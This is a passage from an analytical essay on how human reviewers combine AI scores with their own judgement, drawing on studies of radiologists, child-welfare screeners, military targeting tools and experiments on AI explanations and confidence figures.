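|---|---|---|
| Counted them correctly | 9 | 90% |
| Counted a hospital sign but not the ambulances | 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 | 64% |
| Used an older picture without them | 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18 | 15% |
| Took them for military traffic | 3 ÷ 50 = 0.06 | 6% |

The reviewer sees the same screen in all four rows. Although the reviewer has a calibrated score, good eyesight and a sound estimate of what ambulances imply, the answer could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

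The factor of 50 is a guess, and an enemy who learns that ambulances discourage attacks may park them outside a headquarters. If ambulances are only ten times more likely at a civilian site, the chance in the third row is 47%, still far below 90%. Better estimates of the factor would make the chance in each row more precise, but the reviewer still would not know which row applies.

A reviewer could reasonably infer that the tool probably missed the row of ambulances, since evidence strong enough to keep a building's score at 90% despite them must be rare. But the reviewer is then estimating how the software works from its output, when a line of text such as "satellite image, three weeks old" would have settled the matter.

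### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a physician can misuse a tool's recommendation. The physician may not realise that the recommendation already takes a key test result into account, and so count that result twice. Or the tool may lack important information about the patient, and the physician may defer to it anyway. The paper uses the term "information overlap" for the share of the tool's information that the person already has.

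A radiologist can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a certain shadow is four times as likely in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates an 80% chance of disease, and the tool gives 80% based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats these as separate pieces of evidence multiplies four by four, gets odds of 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. But both estimates rest on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 80%.

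Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI came closer to that opinion than 78% of the participants did. On average, the participants' readings improved when they saw the clinical history but not when they saw the AI's probabilities.

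Radiologists moved towards the AI's probabilities, but by less than they should have. Their answers best fit a pattern in which they gave the AI too little weight and also treated its probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only give the AI too little weight are still better off with it than without it. Treating its probability as independent can leave them worse off, and in some cases it did. The AI's probabilities helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was unsure.

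Amin and colleagues modeled people who don't account for the overlap between their own information and a tool's. When the overlap is low, they still gain from the tool's advice. When it is moderate, a weak tool makes their decisions worse. When it is high, it is always better to let either the person or the tool decide alone. Extra information could never hurt a perfectly rational person, so the loss comes entirely from not knowing about the overlap or not allowing for it. Improving the tool doesn't solve the problem by itself, because in the model the overlap depends mostly on the field of work and hardly changes as tools get better.

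Low overlap can be very valuable. Amin and colleagues give the case of a rare disease where neither doctor nor tool has enough evidence to justify treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in a hundred has the disease, and that the bedside signs and the laboratory pattern found by the tool each multiply the odds by 20. Either finding alone raises the chance of disease to about 17%, and the two together raise it to 80%. But to combine them this way, the doctor has to know that the tool did not use the bedside signs.

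### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a good prediction. A formula based on a man's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, it is sensible to disregard the formula.

Meehl thought that formulas usually beat experts, and he did not mean the broken-leg example as a general licence to overrule formulas. People who look for such exceptions tend to find too many. The example works because a broken leg is rare, so it hardly appears in the data behind the formula. Its effect is also large, and everyone understands how it works, so no statistics are needed to see that it matters.

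It also works because we know what is in the formula. If it uses only the man's age, his job and how often he went to the cinema last year, we can be certain it ignores his leg. Suppose instead that the 90% comes from software with access to his medical records, his messages and his phone's location. The software may already have taken the broken leg into account and still predicted 90%, perhaps because he has booked a wheelchair space. In that case, overruling the prediction because of the leg would repeat the radiologists' mistake. But the software may have no information about the leg, and then it would be a mistake to leave the prediction alone.

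Military software is more like the second case. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that more than 179 data streams feed Maven, the American military's main targeting system. It also cites journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had picked the targets. He could hardly have guessed which data streams had led to any one of them.

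In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested what people do when they know something an algorithm doesn't. They showed people online an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and asked them to make their own. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had valuable information of their own. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

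The ambulance example shows why a fixed average is a poor method. Suppose a reviewer always gives the tool 70% of the weight and estimates the chance at 10% from the picture of the street. With a tool score of 90%, the average is 66%, which is much too high if the tool's data left out the ambulances and much too low if it included them.

In their second experiment, the researchers tested feature transparency, which means letting people see which inputs the algorithm uses, though the algorithm itself could remain a black box. Prediction error fell by 25%, because people became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm and by how much. A third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the prediction, which cut the error by 34%. Forecasting sales is very different from choosing targets, and the list of inputs is much shorter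 for a sales forecast than for Maven. Even so, the second experiment comes close to isolating the effect of knowing which inputs the algorithm uses, which is the one thing the reviewer with the ambulances lacks.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests asking people how far an algorithm's forecast should move to account for information the algorithm did not use, rather than asking for their own forecast. The researchers prove, for a simplified model, that this gives more accurate results when human judgment is noisy, because people's random errors affect only the adjustment. Reviewers can judge the adjustment only if they know what information the algorithm used.

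### When two sound judgments disagree

A reviewer who has only a general impression, and no specific fact to point to, might hope to combine that impression with the score by some rule, such as averaging the two or going with the more confident one. Peng and colleagues prove that no such rule is safe, even if the person and the machine are both perfectly calibrated.

Another invented example shows how this can happen. A tool and a reviewer each rate the same 125 buildings, giving every building either a 90% or a 20% chance of being military.

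| Tool's score | Reviewer's estimate | Buildings | Actually military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 15 | 5 |

The tool and the reviewer are both calibrated. The tool gives 90% to 100 buildings, of which 90 are military, and 20% to 25 buildings, of which 5 are military. The same is true of the reviewer. If each calls a building military when the chance is above 50%, each is correct on 110 of the 125.

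If they combine their estimates where they disagree, the average of 90% and 20% is 55%, so the rule gives "military". Going with the more confident estimate gives the same answer, since 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. But all 20 of the buildings they disagree about are civilian, so the pair get only 100 buildings right, fewer than either would alone.

Among the cases the tool scores at 90% in this city, it is right whenever the reviewer agrees and wrong whenever the reviewer disagrees. Calibration describes those cases as a group, not how often the tool is right once the reviewer's opinion is known. In another city, the cases they disagree on might all be military. Peng and colleagues show that for any fixed rule, except one that amounts to always following the same partner, there is a set of cases where the rule does worse than the less accurate partner.

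A record of past disagreements can help. Anyone who had kept count in this city would soon have noticed that a disagreement meant the building was civilian. Certainty can also help. If one partner is completely certain and also calibrated, it is always safe to follow that partner, so a workable arrangement is for the tool to decide and the person to step in only for obvious errors, as in the broken leg example, or the reverse. Being 95% confident isn't enough. Seeing ambulances at the door wouldn't make a person certain enough to step in, but watching nurses wheel patients inside might.

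When organisations give reviewers only a score and ask them to "use their judgment", no fixed rule for combining the two can be reliable. Any success must come from something else the reviewers know about the tool.

### What a reviewer would need

The ambulance case suggests what should come with a score.

- The inputs and their dates: which pictures, reports and databases went into the score, and when someone collected each of them. This separates most of the rows in the ambulance table.
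- The main reasons: which features raised the score and which lowered it. A list of inputs would show that the tool had a current picture with the ambulances in it. Only the reasons would show that it had counted them as military traffic.
- Known failure conditions: the kinds of case in which the tool has done badly, such as crowded streets, snow or buildings that have changed use, along with how often it was right in each.
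- What would change the result: how the score would move if a given fact were different.

The last item is the least familiar and possibly the most useful. If the reviewer could remove the ambulances from the tool's inputs and run it again, a rise in the score from 90% to 99.8% would show that the tool had counted them at their proper weight, and no change would show that it had not counted them. Adding the ambulances as a new input is less conclusive, because a score that stays at 90% could mean that the tool had already counted them or that it cannot use such information.

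A reviewer can also use a tool's reasons to find her own mistakes. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2026) describes a doctor who prefers one treatment while a tool recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor checks and finds that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. With another patient the tool, though very accurate, might link a condition to ethnicity by mistake, and the doctor could spot that too. If the tool had given only its recommendation, she could not have told whether she had overlooked something or the tool was wrong. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, found that radiologists in a large American hospital became less certain when a tool disagreed with them without giving reasons.

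Lim and colleagues attach a condition. Some explanations come from a second program that imitates the first, and if the imitation is poor, the reasons on the screen are not the ones that produced the score. A reviewer who checks those reasons carefully may be checking the wrong thing. (Whether people make good use of reasons, even accurate ones, is a separate matter, and experiments give mixed answers.)

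American intelligence agencies already expect human analysts to provide much of what these four items cover. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether it still holds, and to explain the basis for any uncertainty. ODNI also wants analysts to separate information from their own assumptions and to consider alternatives. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* adds that readers must be able to find and retrieve the sources. A report containing only "military, 90%" would not meet these requirements.

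Dates deserve particular attention because an old input can look convincing. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target before the American missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026.

A list of known failure conditions will never be complete. The ICRC warns that machine learning systems can fail in ways nobody could have anticipated in testing, and that an enemy will try to cause such failures. The list therefore helps reviewers catch known exceptions, but they depend on the inputs and reasons behind a score to catch new ones.

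### Can a reviewer check a score without reasons?

One objection is that nobody needs reasons if the tool's record is good enough. Lim and colleagues accept part of this. An organisation can test how reliable and fair a black box is by comparing its outputs with known results, without understanding how the tool works.

In principle, such testing could even account for the ambulances. The army could take all the buildings that scored 90% and had ambulances outside, and count how many turned out to be military. If 90% were, reviewers could ignore ambulances. If only 15% were, they would know how far to lower the score.

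Exceptions are rare, so it takes many cases to measure how often the score is right about them. If one high-scoring building in 500 has ambulances outside, then to find a hundred such cases the army needs 50,000 high-scoring buildings and must establish the truth about each one afterwards. It would then have to do the same for school buses, washing on balconies and every other sight that might make a reviewer hesitate. A good record can replace reasons for common kinds of case, but a reviewer most needs help with the uncommon ones.

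A better objection is that the reviewer can check the score against independent evidence. The nurse at the dispensing cabinet could have checked the computer's output against the prescriber's order without any explanation from the computer. The ICRC recommends such checks for military systems and thinks a commander who relied on one output alone would be unlikely to meet the legal duty to consider all available information. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, also ask that users be able to compare a system's output with data from another source.

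This is right, and for some uses it is enough. Suppose the army has enough people to inspect 400 of the city's 10,000 buildings. It can inspect all 376 flagged buildings, find the 180 that are military, and spare the other 196, without an explanation for any of the flags. It will still miss the 20 military buildings that the tool did not flag. But an unexplained tool with many false flags can be an excellent guide to where to look.

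In other cases the reviewer cannot tell whether the evidence is independent. Zhou and Greipl point out that one system's error can pass into others that build on its output, so a second screen that agrees may only be repeating the first. The reviewer has to know which sources the tool used in order to choose a different one. The tool takes in 179 streams of data, so a photograph that seems new to the reviewer may well have been among them.

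Counting the same evidence twice can kill people. Suppose a tool gives a 90% chance that a site is military but doesn't explain its score. A reviewer looking for confirmation finds a photograph of a guard at the gate, which is three times as likely at a military site. If the tool did not have the photograph, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, and the chance from 90% to 96%. If the tool did have it, the chance is still 90%. A commander who considers a wrongful strike 20 times as bad as a missed target needs a chance above 95%, so the photograph permits the strike only if the tool did not have it. A reviewer who unknowingly counts it twice will approve the strike and believe the check was independent.

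Evidence that settles the question by itself avoids these problems. If a patrol looks through the windows and sees hospital beds, it doesn't matter what the tool counted. But the patrol has then done all the work of identifying the building, and the score was useful only for choosing which building to check.

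## What professionals do when the machine gives no reasons

Most reviewers get neither the inputs behind a score nor the reasons for it. Researchers have studied how three groups worked without this information: radiologists in an American hospital, child protection teams in Colorado, and staff on a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania. Unlike the volunteers in most laboratory experiments, these people did the task for a living, with real patients and families.

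### Three departments of one hospital

In 2019 Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months in a large teaching hospital, watching 40 radiologists work on more than 1,000 cases. The chest department looked for lung cancer and the breast department for breast cancer. The children's department estimated bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. Each department had its own AI tool, which had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests but gave no reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own opinion of each case before they opened the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed.

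Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their reports because of the tool. On a CT scan, which shows the body in thin slices, a lung nodule is a small white spot that may be cancer, and hundreds of harmless spots can look much the same. The tool drew a circle around each spot that it classified as a nodule, and it often circled spots that the radiologist had passed over. The radiologists did not know why it had picked one spot and left out another, so they examined the circled area themselves:

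1. They zoomed in on it.
2. They scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, and one that stops abruptly is more likely to be a nodule.
3. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
4. They opened the patient's earlier scans, if there were any, to see whether the spot had changed.
5. They then accepted the mark, overruled it, or revised their opinion in some other way.

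One radiologist had finished his reading when the tool circled three more spots. He went through them, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another radiologist quickly recognised two circled spots as bits of bone that stuck out into the chest.

None of this taught the radiologists how the tool worked. They were studying the lung, and the circle was useful because it gave them a place to look. They also came to depend on the tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist phoned a technician, set the scan aside, and went through it several more times before reluctantly reporting without the tool.

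The children's radiologists had much less to look at. They compared a single X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", although radiologists report whole years, and they could not tell which bones its answer was based on. When its answer differed from theirs, they could only go back to the same X-ray and textbook, and they rarely changed their minds. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the tool put it close to 10. She looked at the pictures again to find out why and decided that the tool's estimate was too high. She may have been right, but she had nothing else to test her opinion against. Software existed that could highlight the parts of the X-ray that most affected the tool's answer, but the hospital had not installed it.

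Breast radiologists had more evidence than that. They had eight views of each patient, earlier mammograms, the medical history and sometimes an ultrasound scan. Their tool also marked places on the image, as the chest tool did. One radiologist described it as if it were saying "This is weird; what do you want to do with it?" But each radiologist saw more than 100 patients a day, with under three minutes for each, and the tool marked many scars and harmless specks of calcium, so they gave its marks a quick look and dismissed them.

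A missing mark did not reassure the radiologists much either. If they were worried about an area, they would order a biopsy whether or not the tool had marked it. This caution may have led to needless tests. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of an area the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague judged the area benign. But the researchers did not have the patients' long-term records, so they could not say how often the tool would have prevented a needless test.

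Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference between the departments depended on whether the tool left the radiologists more certain, how much time they had, and how many other ways they had to examine the case. Three departments are too few to separate these causes. The breast radiologists, for example, had less time than the chest radiologists and found their tool less useful, and either could explain what they did. Enthusiasm for AI does not explain the difference, since all three departments viewed new technology positively and the children's radiologists had been eager to try their tool.

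The study also took place in one well-funded hospital with expert staff, and nobody measured which department diagnosed best. The chest radiologists engaged with their tool, but if they often changed their minds to match its output, they may have adopted its mistakes too. Their method took longer than ordinary reading, which may not suit a hospital that buys such a tool to save time.

### Explaining a score away

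Unlike the breast radiologists, who dismissed their tool's marks with hardly a word, child protection workers in Douglas County, Colorado, talked at length about their tool's risk scores in video-recorded meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 referrals (reports that a child might be suffering abuse or neglect) and decided which ones the agency should investigate.

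The county had recently introduced a tool that gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The county chose at random which teams could see the scores. Those teams read the family's history and the new referral, discussed them, and opened the score only after reaching a view. The screen gave no reasons for the score, but it did show the predicted chance of removal at each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

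Teams paid most attention to very high and very low scores. If one of these scores matched what they had already decided, they remarked on it and went on to the next referral. The researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision. A wrong score that matched a team's own mistake would therefore have gone unquestioned.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The teams had to choose between investigating and closing the referral, and a 12 did not seem to favor either. The percentages on the same screen might have helped, but no team discussed them. A team could have agreed, for example, that a 10% chance of removal justified a visit, and then compared every score with that threshold. A 12 out of 20 sounds like slightly more than an even chance, but even a 20 meant only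 about a one-in-three chance of removal.

The workers spent the most time discussing scores that contradicted their decisions, and they mostly looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They gave three kinds of explanation.

- **Too much history.** They argued that a family with no record would score low however serious the new incident was, and that a family with a long file would score high however minor it was. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind it.
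- **Too much weight on one factor.** A team put one high score down to alcohol, although the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- **Missing context.** The workers knew things that the tool did not use, such as whether a social worker was already visiting, or whether the child lived with the parent who had the bad record.

Some of this was sound, because the workers had learned in training that the tool used past records and not the new referral. A worker reading about a fresh injury therefore knew that the score could not reflect it. The reviewer who sees ambulances outside a building does not know whether the targeting tool's output reflects them.

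Other explanations were guesses. Several workers expected a high score because the parents had criminal records, which the tool did not use. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records went into the score. The workers could also explain away almost any score, attributing one they thought too high to the family's history and one they thought too low to a lack of history. They could use these arguments against a correct score as easily as against a wrong one.

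A high score changed a team's decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to close a referral about physical abuse before it saw the score of 16. A worker then pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team was going to close a referral about sexual abuse because the child already had another one open. After seeing a score of 20, a worker felt uneasy, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two. Neither score gave the team a new fact, but both led workers to go back to something they had already read and take it more seriously.

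Across all the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between the score and the decision to investigate. Nobody followed up the families, so the transcripts don't show whether the scores the teams rejected were accurate. The team that closed the referral with a score of 19 may have been right, or may have left a child in danger. The recordings also come from one county in the first months of a new tool, and the workers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

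A score may be useful even if nobody follows it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another Colorado county, where teams saw a similar unexplained score for some of 4,681 children and not for others. Teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family slightly more often. The children whose scores they could see also had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse and neglect. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's past, which let workers concentrate on the present, but they cannot rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have had the same effect.

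### When the score on the screen was wrong

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch a tool's errors only if they know which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a test possible. The county's child-abuse hotline had used a scoring tool since August 2016, and officials later discovered that it had shown wrong scores for some calls. The tool looked up facts about the family as each call came in, and the database wrongly returned a zero for some of them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

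The scores ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the risk that the agency would remove a child from home or receive another referral about the child. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case for mandatory investigation. Staff could still close a flagged case if a supervisor approved, so the investigation was not actually mandatory.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases the tool flagged and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they did not follow the flags blindly. They did much better when the tool understated the danger. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest that they chose well. Of the investigated cases in this range, the agency later provided services to more than half of the families whose score had been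 too low, and to 15% of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a high-risk case as a flagged one.

Staff behaviour changed when the tool arrived, so they do not seem to have simply ignored it. Before August 2016 they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged, and afterwards 71%.

#### What the staff had in front of them

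Besides the score, the hotline staff had the caller's account, which the tool did not use. They could also open the county's records, which held hundreds of items on the family, such as earlier child welfare cases and criminal history. The fault affected what the tool retrieved but not the records themselves, so if the tool had counted a family's earlier cases as zero, a worker who opened the file could still read about them. Many of the staff had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read such a file.

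The workers do not seem to have succeeded by understanding the tool. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes interviews at the same agency with workers who had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool and were unsure how to combine its long-term predictions with their own view of the immediate danger. Correcting individual cases did not lead them to the fault either. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the values it was using, but they also think staff might have trusted a neat summary and stopped opening the files.

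These results contrast with the flight simulator experiment, in which students missed many events that their computer aid failed to announce. This is probably because the students relied on the aid to tell them when something needed attention, whereas the hotline staff had to deal with every call whatever its score. A low score could mislead the staff about a case, but they still saw it. When software searches a whole city and sends reviewers only the buildings it has flagged, the reviewers have no incoming call to alert them to a building it missed.

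#### How far the evidence goes

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later re-analysed the fault with more careful statistics in a second paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that it had not occurred at random, and that the cases with understated scores were riskier than other cases that deserved the same score. Staff may have responded to alarming calls without suspecting that the score was wrong. This makes no difference to the child, but it makes the study stronger evidence that staff used other information than it is that they could spot a bad score.

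Fogliato and colleagues counted 1,958 referrals that lacked a flag they should have had, but only 41 that had a flag they should not have had. So there is a lot of evidence that staff noticed dangers the tool had understated, but very little about whether they could resist a false alarm. A percentage based on 41 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the gap between 66% and 57% could be due to chance.

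The limited evidence on false alarms is less reassuring. Staff seem to have investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to find a family that needed help. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias here. A worker who wanted to close a flagged case had to persuade a supervisor, so it was easier to go along with a false flag than to overrule it. The rule was meant to prevent missed danger, but it may have made false alarms harder to correct.

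### Evidence apart from the score

In all these workplaces, whether reviewers could catch an error depended largely on what information they had besides the score. The hotline staff had the call and the files, and they found most of the dangerous cases that the tool had scored too low. The chest radiologists had a scan they could examine from many angles, and they could tell a rib from a nodule. The children's radiologists had only one X-ray and a textbook, and they could not resolve their disagreements with the tool.

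The chest radiologists' evidence was not strictly independent, because the tool had read the same scan. This did little harm, because recognising a rib settles the question. No single fact in a file can settle a child's future risk, so the Colorado workers depended on knowing what the score included. When they were wrong about this, as they were about criminal records, they risked correcting for something the tool had never counted.

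Professionals need time to use the evidence they have. The breast radiologists, who saw more than 100 patients a day, did not have time to check each mark as their chest colleagues did. The Colorado teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral and had plenty of evidence, but they used much of it to defend decisions they had already made. Forming an opinion before seeing the score let them notice when they disagreed with it, but it also gave them a position to defend.

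Lebovitz and colleagues expect their findings to apply to military experts who carry out targeted attacks. Like the children's radiologists, an officer who receives a score and one satellite picture can only look at the picture again. An officer who also has live video, earlier pictures and a source who knows the street, and has time to consult them, is in a position more like the chest department's.

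The officer also has to know how to use such material. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined the hotline after the tool arrived would do as well as colleagues who had learned to read the files without it. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants. The Allegheny records end in December 2017, too early to answer this, because many of the staff had started before the tool arrived.

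## Asking for reasons that can be checked

An officer with no other view of the target depends on what the tool shows, so it matters what the army asks it to show. People call many of the things a tool can supply besides its answer "explanations," but each could expose a different error.

| What the tool supplies | An error it could expose | An error it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence figure | A guess based on thin evidence | A confident mistake |
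| The factors that weighed most | Parked vehicles counted as military traffic | A relevant fact that the tool never had |
| Passages from its sources | A report that does not contain what the answer attributes to it | A false report, or a better one that the search missed |
| A written justification | A step that contradicts another step or a known fact | A good argument for a wrong answer |
| A warning about where it fails | A crowded street, if the tool does badly there | A kind of failure nobody has met before |

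Researchers have tested all five, mostly on paid volunteers and on tasks much easier to mark than targeting.

### The physicians' demand

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for severe infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could type "why" or "how" to see the rules the program was using. In a 1981 survey by Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of such programs.

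MYCIN showed doctors the rules that had produced its advice, so a doctor who saw a rule that did not fit the patient had found a real mistake. Modern software that learns from data stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can read. Researchers therefore wrote other programs to summarise what the software had done, usually by listing or highlighting the factors that counted most. They hoped reviewers would reject a recommendation when its reasons looked wrong.

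### Explanations that win agreement

In most of the early experiments that seemed to show explanations helped, the AI was far more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often would therefore have raised their scores, and accepting every answer would have raised them further.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, and also highlighting the words that most influenced the AI did not help (88%).

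That average combines a gain and a loss. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did slightly better with explanations even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes on their own.

The logic questions show how an explanation can mislead. One of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, and participants saw the argument for whichever option the AI had chosen. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so there is usually something to say for each of them. The fact that somebody can argue for an answer is therefore very weak evidence that it is right. (The extra detail in the Israeli experiment may have won approval in the same way.)

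People may also skip an explanation because reading it takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and some people also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced these mistakes, because checking the route for walls is much easier than solving the maze. Easier explanations and higher pay for right answers reduced them further. Careless acceptance is therefore partly a choice, and an organisation can influence it by making checks easier or giving mistakes greater consequences.

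Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a decision only as far as it lets people verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether it describes how the AI reached that answer. They sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed such a check, and in 24 it did not. In 21 of those, the person and AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did beat it, but a confidence figure without an explanation worked as well. In the remaining five, which include the mazes and some trivia questions with a source passage, the explanation let people check the answer, and the pair did better than either alone.

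The pattern may be neater than the evidence justifies. Fok and Weld were sorting published studies, so they could know the results when they decided which explanations allowed a check, and they found only five successes. Still, the mechanism makes sense, because checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. The check may work in only one direction, though. A clear route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, a sharp photograph of a missile launcher in a courtyard can settle that a site is military, but a photograph without one doesn't show that the site is civilian. For many tasks, such as predicting whether somebody will commit another crime, no explanation lets a reviewer check the answer when the prediction is made.

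### Confidence figures

People can't verify an answer from a confidence figure, but they can use the figure to decide which answers to check. In the beer experiment, the AI misjudged eight of the 50 reviews, and seven of those were in the half where it was less confident. A checker with time to read only 25 reviews closely should have chosen that half. The AI made the eighth mistake with high confidence, so a checker relying on the figure would not have read that review closely.

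Bansal and colleagues had to correct the AI's confidence figures before showing them to anyone, because the raw figures did not match how often the AI was right. This mismatch is common in such software. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also notes it, and found that an AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people would switch to its answer.

A confidence figure helps decisions only if the reviewer can do better than the tool on the cases where the tool is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly accepted confident recommendations more often than unsure ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. The same review covers work on hedged wording, which made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate.

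Reviewers might learn for themselves that a tool is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), they would have to track the tool's mistakes at each level of confidence, work out how often it is right at that level, and change their habits to match. They cannot begin unless somebody tells them which answers were wrong, and an officer who never hears what a strike hit does not get that feedback. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no such feedback found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

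### Evidence on the same screen

Sources help only if people read them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. The paper's own experiment put the evidence one click away on the same screen. Each of 208 people assessed eight factual claims. An AI judged each claim true or false, gave a percentage for its certainty, and was wrong on half of them. Some participants also got a written explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest got neither. For each claim, participants either used the AI's verdict or asked for more research.

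People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. When asked what they based their decisions on, they most often named the evidence. But 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of those in the two groups that got one, so the explanations replaced some of the reading. Reading less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because nearly everyone still opened at least one document for each claim.

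The researchers had withheld the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess the quality of a source anyway, and took the presence of statistics as a sign of a good one. Statistics are a poor test of quality, since anyone can put a number in a false report.

In a trial run of the same study, participants only had to say whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make people pay attention to it. But if the goal is to judge the claims, concentrating on the documents might be a good result.

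#### Passages against written explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of help for checking AI answers. They asked 162 people to check facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

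Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, and these gaps could be due to chance. But the groups accepted very different shares of the answers, at 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% respectively. From these averages we can estimate what happened to every 100 answers, of which 70 were right and 30 wrong.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Right answers rejected (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) |
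|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 6 | 8 |
| Three passages | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| Written explanation | 25 | 1 | 18 |

People given explanations were the fastest, and they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People given passages caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers, perhaps because the passage they needed was missing.

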